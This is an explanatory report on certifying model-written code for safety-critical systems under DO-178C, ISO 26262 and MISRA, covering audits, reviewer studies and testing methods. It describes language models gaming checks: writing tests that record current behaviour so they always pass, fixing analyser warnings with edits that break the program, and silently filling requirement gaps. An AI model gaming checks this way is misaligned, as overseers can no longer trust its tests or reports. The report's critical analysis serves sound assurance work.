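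For this reason, DO-178C requires teams to write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests cover. Any gap points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that nobody asked for. A language model told to raise coverage to 100% may instead write tests from the code. It can choose inputs that reach every branch and record whatever the code currently does as the expected result, so the tests would pass even with the brackets in the wrong place.

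### Complexity limits and coding rules

These standards make little use of the metrics from earlier sections. ISO 26262 highly recommends low complexity and a restricted subset of the programming language at every level, but it doesn't set a maximum for cyclomatic complexity. Under DO-178C, each team writes its own coding standard and, at levels A to C, must check that the code follows it.

Many teams adopt the MISRA guidelines for this purpose. In *MISRA Compliance:2020*, the MISRA consortium expects projects to use metrics to find code that needs more review and testing, but it offers no thresholds because they depend on the industry and the project (MISRA, 2020). A function with a complexity of 30 therefore doesn't automatically fail, but its developers may need many tests to cover it.

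### When does a tool need qualification?

A faulty compiler can introduce an error into a correct program, and a faulty analyser can fail to detect an error. Safety standards therefore require evidence, called tool qualification, before a team may rely on a tool's output without fully checking it.

Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it replaces, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output in the way the standard specifies. A companion document, DO-330, describes how to qualify the tool at one of five levels. A code generator for level A software needs the strictest level, TQL-1, which demands rigour comparable to developing level A software itself. A tool that can only miss errors, such as an analyser, usually needs the least strict level, TQL-5.

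A code generator needs no qualification if the team reviews and tests its output as thoroughly as handwritten code. The result is similar under ISO 26262, where a tool's classification depends on whether a fault in the tool could introduce or hide an error, and on how likely the team is to prevent or detect this. If the team can justify high confidence in detection, the tool gets the lowest "tool confidence level" and needs no qualification.

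The simplest way to use a language model under the existing standards is for the team to treat its code as a draft by an unreliable programmer and do all the usual checks. The savings are limited because checking, which is a large part of the cost of most software, still has to be done in full.

A team may therefore be tempted to have the model also write the tests and review the code. If nobody verifies the model's work, the team is using the model as an unqualified verification tool.

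Qualifying a language model would be difficult because the team would have to state what the tool does and show that it does so reliably. This is much easier for "reports every unused variable" than for "writes correct C from English". The evidence could also expire quickly. According to Zietsman, a team can reuse a qualification without further work only if the tool, its version and its environment stay the same, and users of a company's chatbot may have no control over updates. Running an open model on the team's own computers would solve that problem, but the team would still have to show that the model writes correct code.

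### Code generators and language models

Safety engineers have used code generators for decades, but in their field "automatic code generation" usually means something quite different from generating code with a language model. Standards that cover those generators therefore don't necessarily cover language models.

In January 2025 the consortium published an introduction to its guidelines on the subject. MISRA (2025) describes an engineer who draws a control system as a diagram in a modelling language such as Simulink. The engineer can run the diagram as a simulation. A generator then translates it into C, much as a compiler translates C into machine instructions.

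Because the diagram can run, the team can compare the code with it. MISRA explains that ISO 26262 requires "back-to-back" testing, in which the team runs the same test cases on the diagram and the generated code and checks that the results are comparable. The standard also lets teams do some testing on the diagram before they generate any code.

A request in English can't be run on the same test cases as the code, so people have to decide what the request means for each input. A language model may also write different programs for the same request. Some settings make its answer repeatable, but that answer could still be wrong.

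MISRA warns that even the older generators can produce code with undefined behaviour, and that some modelling languages are less precisely defined than C. It therefore considers similar criteria appropriate for generated and handwritten code.

The two approaches can also be combined. *Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between generating code directly from text and going through an intermediate model. One project it covers turns written requirements into a Simulink diagram and then into C. An engineer can inspect and simulate the diagram before any C exists. This makes the translation into code easier to check, but someone still has to notice if the language model has produced the wrong diagram.

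### MISRA's position in 2025

The January 2025 document does not mention language models. Most public information about MISRA's position on them comes from companies that sell MISRA checkers.

Rozenau (2025), in *How MISRA C 2025 Is Tackling AI & Rust Challenges*, reports that MISRA holds code from language models to the same standard as code written by people, because the models lack the deterministic guarantees of generators like Simulink's. He says that static analysis, peer review and unit testing are all mandatory. Rozenau writes for Parasoft, which sells a MISRA checker with AI-assisted repairs, but he probably knows the guidelines well, since the page for Parasoft's webinar *MISRA C 2025* describes him as a contributing member of the team that developed them.

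According to DEVOPSdigest's *Parasoft Expedites Support for New MISRA C:2025 Compliance Standard*, a Parasoft announcement, teams are advised not to apply the relaxed rule categories for auto-generated code to AI-generated code. These categories let a project ignore some advisory rules. In Flaherty's *MISRA-C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C*, Jill Britton of Perforce, another toolmaker, explains that the categories are lenient because people never read or edit the auto-generated code they were meant for, so a rule against confusing the letter l with the digit 1 serves no purpose.

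The consortium's own documents fit the position that Parasoft reports. *MISRA Compliance:2020* gives special treatment to "adopted code", which comes from outside the project and which the team often can't change. Its examples include the output of modelling tools. But the team can edit code that a language model writes during the project, and will probably have to maintain it. Engineers using a modelling tool such as Simulink fix the diagram and generate the code again, whereas a second request to a language model may produce a different program, so people usually keep and change the code itself.

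### Why a clean analyser report isn't compliance

MISRA compliance requires much more than having a model rewrite its code until a MISRA checker reports no violations. The consortium defines the requirements in its compliance document, which it has made mandatory for users of recent editions of the C guidelines.

A project must have an enforcement plan that shows how the team checks each guideline, whether with a compiler, an analyser or a manual review. The plan must include each tool's version and settings, and evidence that the tool can detect the violations it is supposed to find. Without one, a lack of warnings may only mean that the tool doesn't check some of the rules.

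No analyser can reliably check every program against some MISRA rules, such as the one against reading a variable before it has a value. MISRA calls such rules undecidable and warns that an absence of messages from the analyser does not necessarily mean that the code complies. Compliance with other guidelines, which MISRA calls directives, depends on documents or requirements that are not in the code.

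Compliant code can also contain violations. The guidelines fall into three categories:

- Nobody may break a mandatory guideline.
- A project may break a required guideline only with an approved deviation.
- A project should follow advisory guidelines as far as is practical, and must identify violations but needs no formal deviation for them.

A deviation needs a written reason, an assessment of the risks and the consent of a designated technical authority. The developer's convenience is not an acceptable reason. In MISRA's sample record, a team breaks a rule about arithmetic types because following it would make the compiler produce slow code. The software might then miss its timing requirements, and the vehicle might exceed its legal limit for hydrocarbon emissions. Whoever judges this deviation has to understand the rule, the compiler and the engine.

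At the end, the supplier gives the customer the deviation records and a summary of the level of compliance with each guideline. The supplier must also keep records showing that its staff understand the guidelines and the language. MISRA advises developers to check code as they write it, because repairs late in a project can introduce new defects. Automated repair carries the same risk. In Kadam's experiments, repairs based on analyser feedback sometimes broke working programs.

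### Audits of model-written code

Several researchers have run MISRA checkers on code from language models. Their results cover only the violations that a tool can find, which are one part of compliance.

Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, asked five free chatbots to write a C++ program that implements popular checksum algorithms, which detect errors in transmitted data. The prompt required full MISRA compliance. He used the analyser PC-lint Plus to check one program from each chatbot against MISRA C++:2008, then asked each chatbot to find and fix all violations of three common rules.

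| Chatbot | Lines | Violations | Fixed, for the three common rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 60 | 13 | 7 of 12 |
| ChatGPT | 69 | 18 | 9 of 9 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 68 | 25 | 3 of 9 |
| Gemini | 65 | 32 | 13 of 19 |
| Meta AI | 52 | 67 | 10 of 30 |

None of the programs complied, and the one with the fewest violations did not compile. The number of violations is a poor measure of how dangerous the code is. Twelve of ChatGPT's 18 violations come from a single line of test data, because the checker flagged each number separately. Each chatbot wrote only one program, so another attempt might have changed the ranking.

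Umer also asked the chatbots to repair individual violations, and some repairs satisfied the rule without improving the program. Meta AI's program calculated three checksums and never used them. When Umer pointed out that one result was unused, Meta AI made the main function return it. By convention, a main function returns 0 to report success, so the repaired program would usually report a failure. To fix a similar problem, Copilot added a statement that marks the value as used but does nothing with it.

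In *Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models*, a student report from Middle East Technical University, Öztop (2026) did a similar test in C with models from December 2025. He gave six assistants two tasks, three times each, and checked the resulting 36 files against MISRA C:2012. One task was the CRC16 checksum. The other was COBS, an encoding that removes zero bytes from data and requires more careful memory handling.

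| Assistant | Violations per file, CRC16 | Violations per file, COBS | COBS programs that worked at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1 of 3 |
| Gemini | 0.3 | 3.0 | 2 of 3 |
| ChatGPT | 1.0 | 5.3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek | 1.3 | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| GitHub Copilot | 2.0 | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0.7 | 15.3 | 2 of 3 |

Öztop sees a "compliance paradox" in these results, because Claude had the fewest violations on COBS and the most broken programs. This is weak evidence for a trade-off, since Claude had only one more failure than four of the others, and Microsoft Copilot had the most violations without being more reliable. The report lists a Claude version that Anthropic had not released by December 2025, so it's unclear which model Öztop tested.

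ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot also wrote a decoder, although the task was only to write an encoder. Under DO-178C, the decoder would be code without a requirement, and the team would have to remove or justify it, even though it might be welcome in an ordinary project.

About half of the violations on COBS (68 of 132) were of one advisory rule, which recommends that a function have a single exit point. Programmers often break it deliberately, for example by leaving a function early when the input is invalid. Rozenau reports that MISRA C:2025 made this rule optional, so the same files could have about half as many violations under the newer edition. Some projects may still have to follow it, because ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 also recommend single exit points. Only three violations concerned pointer arithmetic that could produce an invalid memory address, but these are probably far more dangerous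 than extra exit points.

Better prompts can remove many violations. *Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%* tested four models, including GPT-5 and o3, against the newer MISRA C++:2023 on 26 C++ tasks, with 20 runs per condition. Without special instructions, the models' code had 23 to 29 violations per 1,000 lines, mostly of an advisory rule against using the standard names for integer types. Adding short instructions about the 3, 5 or 10 rules that each model broke most often reduced violations by 44 to 83%, to about 4 per 1,000 lines for GPT-5 and o3.

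The instructions also reduced violations of rules they did not mention, which suggests the models learned something more general than how to avoid particular warnings. But for two combinations of model and instructions, significantly fewer programs passed their tests. The researchers recommend starting with three or five rules and adding more only if the programs keep working.

Umer's programs had about 490 violations per 1,000 lines, roughly 20 times as many as these models had without special instructions. The models, tasks and editions of the rules all differed, so the gap doesn't measure how much models have improved. Companies have released much stronger models since these audits, and those may well break fewer rules. An audit of current models would be more useful if it separated violations that could cause a failure from matters of style.

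### What regulators have addressed

Most of what aviation and medical regulators have published about AI concerns products that contain a trained model, such as an aircraft system that recognises runways with a neural network. Nobody can trace the network's behaviour to requirements line by line. Using a language model to write ordinary C for a flight computer raises a different question, because the finished program contains no neural network and people can review it like any other code.

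Zietsman describes two documents on AI systems in aviation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed guidance on trustworthy AI in its notice NPA 2025-07, and the standards body EUROCAE is preparing ED-324, a standard with a target date of December 2026. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure that lets manufacturers of AI-enabled devices agree some future changes to the AI in advance. None of these settles whether a language model may write conventional safety software. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance likewise focuses on AI within aircraft systems.

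ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, comes closer because its scope includes using AI systems to design and develop safety functions. However, a technical report provides information, not requirements, so a team can't certify its software against it.

### Does it matter who wrote the code?

One view is that the existing standards are sufficient because compliance depends on evidence. If the requirements, code, tests and reviews all meet the standard, it shouldn't matter whether a person or a model wrote the code. Human programmers also misread requirements and make mistakes, which is why the standards require so many checks. Level A software must be reviewed even if the programmer has an excellent reputation. The exemption for tools with fully verified output supports this view, as does the position that Parasoft attributes to MISRA.

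The opposing view is that the standards assume the code's author understood the requirement. That understanding matters because testing alone can't provide all the confidence that safety requires. For large aircraft, regulators expect the probability of a catastrophic failure to be about one in a billion or less per flight hour. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no team can show this by running the software and waiting for failures. The standards therefore also rely on a careful development process, which used to depend partly on the programmer's care.

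Programmers also act as an informal check on the requirements. In the boiler example, a programmer who knows steam systems might ask what the function should do if the pressure sensor fails. DO-178C expects programmers to report such gaps so that the team can correct the requirements. A model can also flag gaps, but if it is told only to write the function, it may fill them in without reporting them.

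Models can also make weak evidence look strong. A model can write a plausible link from every line of code to a requirement in a few minutes, but the links are weak evidence unless somebody checks them. Review by several agents can likewise look more independent than it is. Woven by Toyota's *Agentic AI for a Zero Accident Future* describes a tool in which one agent proposes fixes for MISRA violations, another reviews their readability and structure, and a third checks compliance. Separate roles may catch many mistakes, but if the agents run on the same model, they may also misread a requirement in the same way, which independent review is meant to prevent.

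Despite these objections, a team can apply every step of the standards to model-written code, and the usual checks may well be enough for software at the lower levels. However, the same documents can provide less assurance when nobody on the team has thought through the code. Staff records won't reveal this problem, because they document that an engineer had the right training, not that she understood a particular function.

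A sensible precaution would be to assign each safety-related function to a named engineer who must be able to explain, without the model's help, how the code meets its requirement. People should also write the requirements and work out the expected test results from them before they see the model's code. These steps would slow the work, but they would restore much of what programmers used to provide under the standards.

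## Why can code with good scores still be wrong?

Safety standards require people to check code against its requirements. A tool computes a code metric from the program's text alone, without using those requirements, so even a better formula can't measure whether the code meets them.

### One program, two specifications

The Julian calendar, which most of Europe used before the Gregorian one, has a leap year every four years without exception. Under it, 1500 was a leap year. A historian working with dates from that period could therefore use this familiar function:

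```python
def by_four(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The function is correct for the Julian calendar and wrong for the Gregorian one. Its text is the same in both cases, so its cyclomatic complexity is 1 either way, and every other metric is also unchanged.

For any program p, let m(p) be the score a tool gives it, and let C(p, s) be whether it is correct under specification s. If C(p, s₁) is true and C(p, s₂) is false, a measure of correctness would have to give p two different scores. But m(p) is a single number, because s is not among its inputs. This holds for any such metric, however sophisticated, and for any combination of them.

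A language model can review code by guessing what the program should do from clues the code usually contains, such as names and comments. But it is then checking the code against a guess, which may be wrong. For example, the model can't tell from the name `is_leap` alone which calendar the user meant.

### Rice's theorem

Giving the tool a precise specification solves this problem, but in general no algorithm can decide for every program whether it meets the specification. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that this holds for every property of a program's behaviour except trivial ones, which all programs have or none do.

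It's easy to see why for the leap-year rule. Suppose somebody had a perfect checker for it, and wanted to know whether an unrelated program called `task` ever finishes. They could give the checker this function:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    task()
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

The function returns the right answer for every year if `task` finishes, and never returns anything if `task` runs forever. So we could use the checker's verdict to tell whether `task` finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so the perfect checker can't exist.

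The theorem rules out a tool that gives the right answer for every program, but a tool can still give the right answer for many programs and report "unknown" for the rest. Analysers can prove or refute particular properties in this way. For example, if three sensor readings each lie between 0 and 1,000, their sum is at most 3,000. A 32-bit integer can hold values above 2 billion, so a tool can prove that adding the readings will never cause an overflow. But the specification probably requires more than the absence of overflow.

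Metrics that correlate with defects can help a team decide which files to inspect first, but they can't establish whether a particular function is correct.

### A wrong function with better scores

Suppose three sensors measure a machine's temperature so that the controller can cope if one fails. The requirement is to take the median, or middle value, of the three readings. A single broken sensor then can't push the result outside the range of the two working ones.

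Here is a correct version in C, followed by one that a model might write after misreading the requirement. (`float64_t` is a number that can have a fractional part.)

```c
/* Median */
float64_t combine(float64_t a, float64_t b, float64_t c)
{
    float64_t low = a;
    float64_t high = b;
    float64_t result = c;

    if (a > b) {
        low = b;
        high = a;
    }
    if (c < low) {
        result = low;
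    } else if (c > high) {
        result = high;
    } else {
        /* c is the median */
    }
    return result;
}

/* Mean */
float64_t combine(float64_t a, float64_t b, float64_t c)
{
    return (a + b + c) / 3.0;
}
```

| | Median (right) | Mean (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Source lines | 17 | 4 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 4 | 1 |
| Cognitive complexity | 4 | 0 |
| Result for 99, 100, 101 | 100 | 100 |
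| Result for 100, 100, 0 | 100 | 66.7 |

In the last row, one sensor has failed and reads 0. If the controller is meant to shut the machine down at 90 degrees, the wrong version leaves it running at 100.

The wrong version has better scores on every metric in the table. It would probably also satisfy the MISRA guidelines, since it has a single exit and uses no pointers or mixed types. A single test with the readings 99, 100 and 101 passes and runs all of the wrong version's code. The same test reaches only half of the branches in the correct version.

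Tests that fully cover the correct version can still miss the error. A tester could add the same readings in two other orders, 101, 100, 99 and 99, 101, 100. The mean function passes all three tests, even though together they reach every branch of the median function and achieve MC/DC, because each decision has only one condition.

When all the sensors work and their errors are random, the mean is usually slightly closer to the true temperature than the median. If the specification required the mean, the short version would be correct and the long one wrong, but neither version's scores would change.

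Generated code can have a simple structure and still behave badly. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared human code with code from ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder. The models' code was generally simpler but had more high-risk security vulnerabilities. One possible reason is that omitting input checks makes a program both simpler and less safe. These models are now old, so the size of the difference may have changed.

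### Which errors escape?

Misread or missing requirements are probably the hardest errors to detect from the code. Suppose that an aircraft needs an inspection after 500 flight hours or 300 flights, whichever comes first:

```python
due = hours >= 500 or flights >= 300
```

An aircraft that makes half-hour trips reaches 300 flights after 150 hours. If the programmer writes `and` instead of `or`, the inspection isn't due until 500 hours, when the aircraft has made 1,000 flights. Changing that word doesn't affect length, cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity or Halstead volume.

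Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, used five functions to test whether models could find similar planted errors. He first tried five textbook mistakes, such as omitting the century rule for leap years, and Claude found all of them in every run. The later errors were wrong only under the conventions of a particular field, such as insurance or aircraft maintenance. Four models from three families found between 0% and 100% of these, depending on the model and on how obscure the convention was. The experiment is very small, with one error per function, but it fits the argument that a reviewer who knows the convention can supply the missing part of the specification.

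Code with wrong units or constants can also score well. The condition `altitude < 500` looks the same whether the altitude is in feet or metres, though 500 feet is only about 152 metres. Some tools can check units, but only if programmers declare them. A wrong constant may also have an effect too small to notice. One of Zietsman's functions divided insurance premiums by a fixed 365 days instead of the actual length of the year. For a customer who pays $730 a year and cancels after 100 days of a leap year, the error is about 55 cents.

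Coverage doesn't reveal missing cases because it counts only the branches in the code. A program with 20 branches, all tested, has 100% coverage even if it does nothing about a failed sensor. If a programmer adds two branches to handle the failure, coverage drops to 20/22, or 91%, until somebody tests them.

Timing and concurrency errors depend on when operations run. Suppose a bank account holds $100 and two requests to withdraw $80 arrive together. If the program checks the balance for both requests before it subtracts either amount, it pays out $160. Tests that make one withdrawal at a time will still pass. Some analysers detect common forms of this mistake, but they can't determine from the program's text alone whether the program will meet a deadline. A function that must finish within 50 milliseconds might take 40 on one processor and 70 on another.

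Components that each follow their own specification can also fail when combined. For example, one component might report a broken thermometer as −1, while another treats −1 as a temperature. Even code that has been proven to match its specification can fail if the specification's assumptions are false. Zietsman gives the example of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Its specification is a table of outputs, and engineers can verify that a neural network reproduces the table for every input. But the table assumes perfect sensors and a cooperative pilot in the other aircraft. If either assumption is false, the safety argument fails even though the network still matches the table.

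### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show how much harm a badly chosen requirement can do. Boeing had changed the size and position of the engines on this model. It added a software function called MCAS to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s, as the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) explains. When a sensor reported a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

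Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The FAA (2020), in its *Preliminary Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*, describes how MCAS contributed:

1. One sensor gave a falsely high reading. MCAS used only that sensor, so it pushed the nose down.
2. The pilots corrected this with a switch that moves the stabiliser electrically. Releasing the switch reset MCAS.
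3. Five seconds later, with the sensor still reading high, MCAS pushed the nose down again. This could repeat indefinitely.
4. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position. After several commands, the pilots could no longer compensate with the elevator, their normal control for raising the nose.

The FAA lists seven safety issues, and in none of them did the MCAS code depart from its requirements. To fix the three design problems in this sequence, Boeing changed the control laws, the rules for what the function should do. MCAS now uses both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time they indicate a high angle, and stops while the pilots still have enough control over the nose.

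The same list does include a different function that failed to meet its requirements. The "AOA DISAGREE" alert should have warned pilots on every 737 MAX when the two sensors gave different readings, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display. So the FAA did report such failures when it found them. This doesn't prove that the MCAS code fully met its requirements, but a coding error is not the official explanation for either crash.

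The Indonesian investigators' report, KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), also identified reliance on one sensor as a cause of the Lion Air crash. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the finding that Boeing's assumptions about the crew's response were "incorrect and inconsistent" with the company's rating of the hazard as "major". Boeing had followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. The hazard rating determines how much checking the standards require, so a wrong assumption about pilots can also weaken the checks on the software.

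The FAA had an international panel review the original certification in JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to AVweb's *Review Panel*, the panel found that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function. Checking each component separately would not reveal this kind of interaction failure.

The original design would probably have scored better on the metrics. Reading one sensor takes fewer decisions than comparing two, and limiting repeated commands adds more conditions. Boeing's safer version is therefore almost certainly more complex, just as the median function is more complex than the mean.

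*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) claims that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft has been attributed to a failure in software developed and certified under DO-178. Given the two 737 MAX crashes, this can be true only if "failure" means that the software departed from its requirements. Under DO-178, the software's requirements come from an earlier assessment of the whole aircraft. If that assessment is wrong, a team can follow the standard perfectly and still produce a dangerous function.

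### Does tidy code hide errors from reviewers?

Reviewers could in principle catch every class of error above, because they can compare code with its requirements and with the rest of the system. In human code, confused names and untidy structure also hint at where the programmer was careless. Language models write neat code even when they have misread the task, so this hint may be missing. Practitioners in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) similarly complained that an agent presents all parts of a change in the same way, even though it may be much less confident about some than others.

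Reviewers could plausibly miss more errors in tidy code than in untidy code, but the available studies don't test this properly. They measure how well people and models judge AI-written code in general. A proper test would plant the same errors in tidy and untidy code and count how many of them reviewers find in each.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment with people. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. The 86 participants, two-thirds of them professional developers, saw short Python functions with assertions written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and decided whether each assertion described the function correctly.

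Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Those who spotted an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who missed it took 97.

Participants did worst on an assertion about a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. Only 10% noticed that the assertion wrongly kept duplicates from the first list. For another function, 82% spotted the incorrect assertion but only 18% accepted the correct one. Programming experience didn't predict accuracy.

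Incorrect assertions had a slightly higher cyclomatic complexity than correct ones (4.85 against 4.28), but this difference didn't explain why people missed the incorrect ones. Halstead difficulty and cognitive complexity didn't differ significantly between correct and incorrect assertions. Explanatory comments brought no overall benefit. Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions made people less accurate than exact comments did, and more confident than no comment did. Such comments would raise the Maintainability Index.

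The experiment had no human-written assertions for comparison, so it doesn't show that AI-written ones are especially deceptive. An assertion is also harder to judge than some ordinary code. But these functions were only a few lines long and came with clear descriptions, which real changes often lack.

Telling reviewers that a model wrote the code may help a little. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners reviewing human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. The practitioners looked at the labelled code for up to 60% longer, but their eye movements showed no sign of more thorough reading. Khojah and colleagues didn't measure how many faults they found. An earlier eye-tracking experiment, *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), found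 that developers who knew an LLM had written the code were better at checking and repairing it, but had a higher mental workload.

A second model can also review the code. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches for Django, a framework for building websites. Every patch had passed its benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels. The reviewing models could read the whole project and run their own tests. Each reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work the model does before answering.

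| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Across all settings, the models accepted a wrong patch in 290 of 495 reviews (59%) and rejected a correct one in 27 of 315 (9%). Rejections were therefore fairly informative about whether a patch was correct, unlike acceptances. These figures may overstate the models' errors, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches the issue may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product uses AI reviewers, so they had little commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

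Other reviewing models make the opposite mistake. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that five models often judged correct code as failing its requirements, and that detailed prompts may lead them to report faults that don't exist. Shen and colleagues told their reviewers to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a serious functional defect, which may explain the low rate of false alarms. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) describes how a judging model can also become more lenient when a comment claims that the code is correct or that an expert wrote it.

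Combining people and models doesn't automatically solve the problem. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The reviews helped them find additional minor issues but no additional serious ones, and didn't save them time.

Many errors may survive because nobody looks for them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined proposed changes to open-source projects for AI research and development. Somebody other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes without detected AI use. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with AI use, and it fell below 30% for "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line. By June 2026 that rate had dropped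 to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes with AI use and to 46% for other changes. Reviewers may have less time for everyone's code, although some of the other changes probably contain undisclosed AI-written code.

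## Which checks test correctness more directly, and what do they leave open?

A reviewer can easily overlook that a function computes a mean instead of a median, but a test with the sensor readings 100, 100 and 0 exposes the mistake. The hard part is knowing which inputs to try. Mutation testing, property-based testing and differential testing help find such inputs, while formal verification instead uses a proof that covers every permitted input. All of these checks still depend on someone correctly specifying what the code should do.

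### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, plants one small fault in each, and runs the tests on every faulty copy, or "mutant". The score is

mutation score = mutants that fail at least one test / all mutants

Take the rule for aircraft inspections, `hours >= 500 or flights >= 300`. Suppose one test says that an aircraft with 600 hours and 400 flights is due, and another that an aircraft with 100 hours and 100 flights isn't. Together they achieve full decision coverage, but they miss most of these faults:

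| Planted fault | Two tests | Four tests |
|---|---|---|
| `or` becomes `and` | missed | detected |
| `hours >= 500` becomes `hours > 500` | missed | detected |
| `flights >= 300` becomes `flights > 300` | missed | detected |
| The whole condition becomes `False` | detected | detected |

The two extra tests use an aircraft with 500 hours and 100 flights and one with 150 hours and 300 flights, both of which are due. They raise the score from 25% to 100%.

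The main drawback is computing time. With 1,000 mutants and a suite that takes a minute, running the suite on every mutant takes almost 17 hours. Some mutants also behave exactly like the original, so no test can detect them. In the median function, for example, changing `a > b` to `a >= b` only swaps two equal readings. Somebody has to recognise such mutants or accept a score below 100%.

Undoing a bug fix puts a realistic fault back into the code. If the tests that came with the fix still pass, they are no evidence that the fix did anything. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, tried the same check on 30 merged changes that coding agents had made to speed up open-source projects. The tests could run on the old code in 28 cases, and in 17 of those they all passed.

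An ordinary test of behaviour is supposed to pass on both versions, because faster code should give the same results as before. The sample was small, at 30 changes, and Qi and colleagues chose only changes that included a test. Even so, only 2 of the 30 came with tests that failed on the old code for a performance reason. One test allowed 100 milliseconds for a job that the old code did in about 41 microseconds. The tests ran a median of 89% of the relevant changed lines, so a coverage report would have looked fine. When the researchers measured performance, 9 of the 30 changes brought no significant gain or made the code slower.

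Like coverage, mutation testing can't reveal a missing requirement, because it only alters existing code. If a leap-year function checks only `year % 4 == 0`, no mutant of that check would lead a tester to think of century years.

### Property-based testing

In property-based testing, a programmer states a property that should hold for every input, and a tool generates inputs to look for one that violates it. The usual tool for Python is the Hypothesis library. When it finds a failure, it looks for a simpler input that fails in the same way, which makes the fault easier to understand.

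The result depends heavily on the choice of law. Here are four laws for the function that combines three sensor readings (ignoring rounding):

| Law | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| The order of the readings doesn't matter | holds | holds |
| The result lies between the smallest and the largest reading | holds | holds |
| Adding 10 to every reading adds 10 to the result | holds | holds |
| Raising the highest reading further doesn't change the result | holds | fails |

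A programmer who stated only the first three laws could run a million random inputs and never notice that the function was wrong. The last law comes from the reason for using a median, which is to keep one broken sensor from affecting the result much.

Running the tests takes little compute, but generating suitable inputs can be difficult. If a function accepts only lists of positive numbers in increasing order, random lists will almost never qualify. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *DafnyCert* when they ran Hypothesis on methods from two benchmarks of model-generated Dafny, a language for verified programs. They wrote a component that recognises common input conditions and builds inputs to match. It could handle every condition for 74.9% of the 3,031 methods that had input conditions. For the others, the tool had to generate at least some values blindly and discard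 the unsuitable ones.

Even with good inputs, passing shows only that the tool found no counterexample. A law can also hold for many wrong programs, as the table shows.

### Differential testing

Differential testing compares two programs that should behave identically, so nobody has to work out the expected results. For the leap-year function, Python's `calendar.isleap` can serve as the reference. The function without the century rule differs from it in 3 of every 400 years. Testing 100 random years therefore has about a 53% chance of revealing the error, and testing 1,000 is almost certain to reveal it.

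Rajan used this method to compare passing patches with human fixes. Qi and colleagues used it to compare the code before and after each of 30 merged changes, and their newly generated tests gave different results for 24 of them. The difference was intended or harmless in 10 cases. The other 14 changes altered the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions didn't mention, and 10 of those 14 failed or gave a different result on inputs the code was meant to handle. In one, a limit on how often clients could send requests stopped working properly once more than 1,024 clients were active. In another, a failed permission check for one role could block access that its parent role allowed.

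The method needs a reference program, which a new feature usually doesn't have. It suits translations and optimisations best because the old version is available. People still have to judge each difference, and the method doesn't detect mistakes that both programs share.

### Formal verification

Formal verification starts with a contract, which is a specification in a language that a tool can process. The precondition, usually marked `requires`, describes the permitted inputs. The postcondition, marked `ensures`, describes what must be true of the result. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, treats a verified program as having three parts: an implementation, a specification and proof material. The work typically goes like this:

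1. A person or a model writes the contract and the code.
2. They add hints for the proof, such as a loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats.
3. The tool turns the code and the contract into logical formulas that must hold for every permitted input.
4. A machine checks the proof of each formula.

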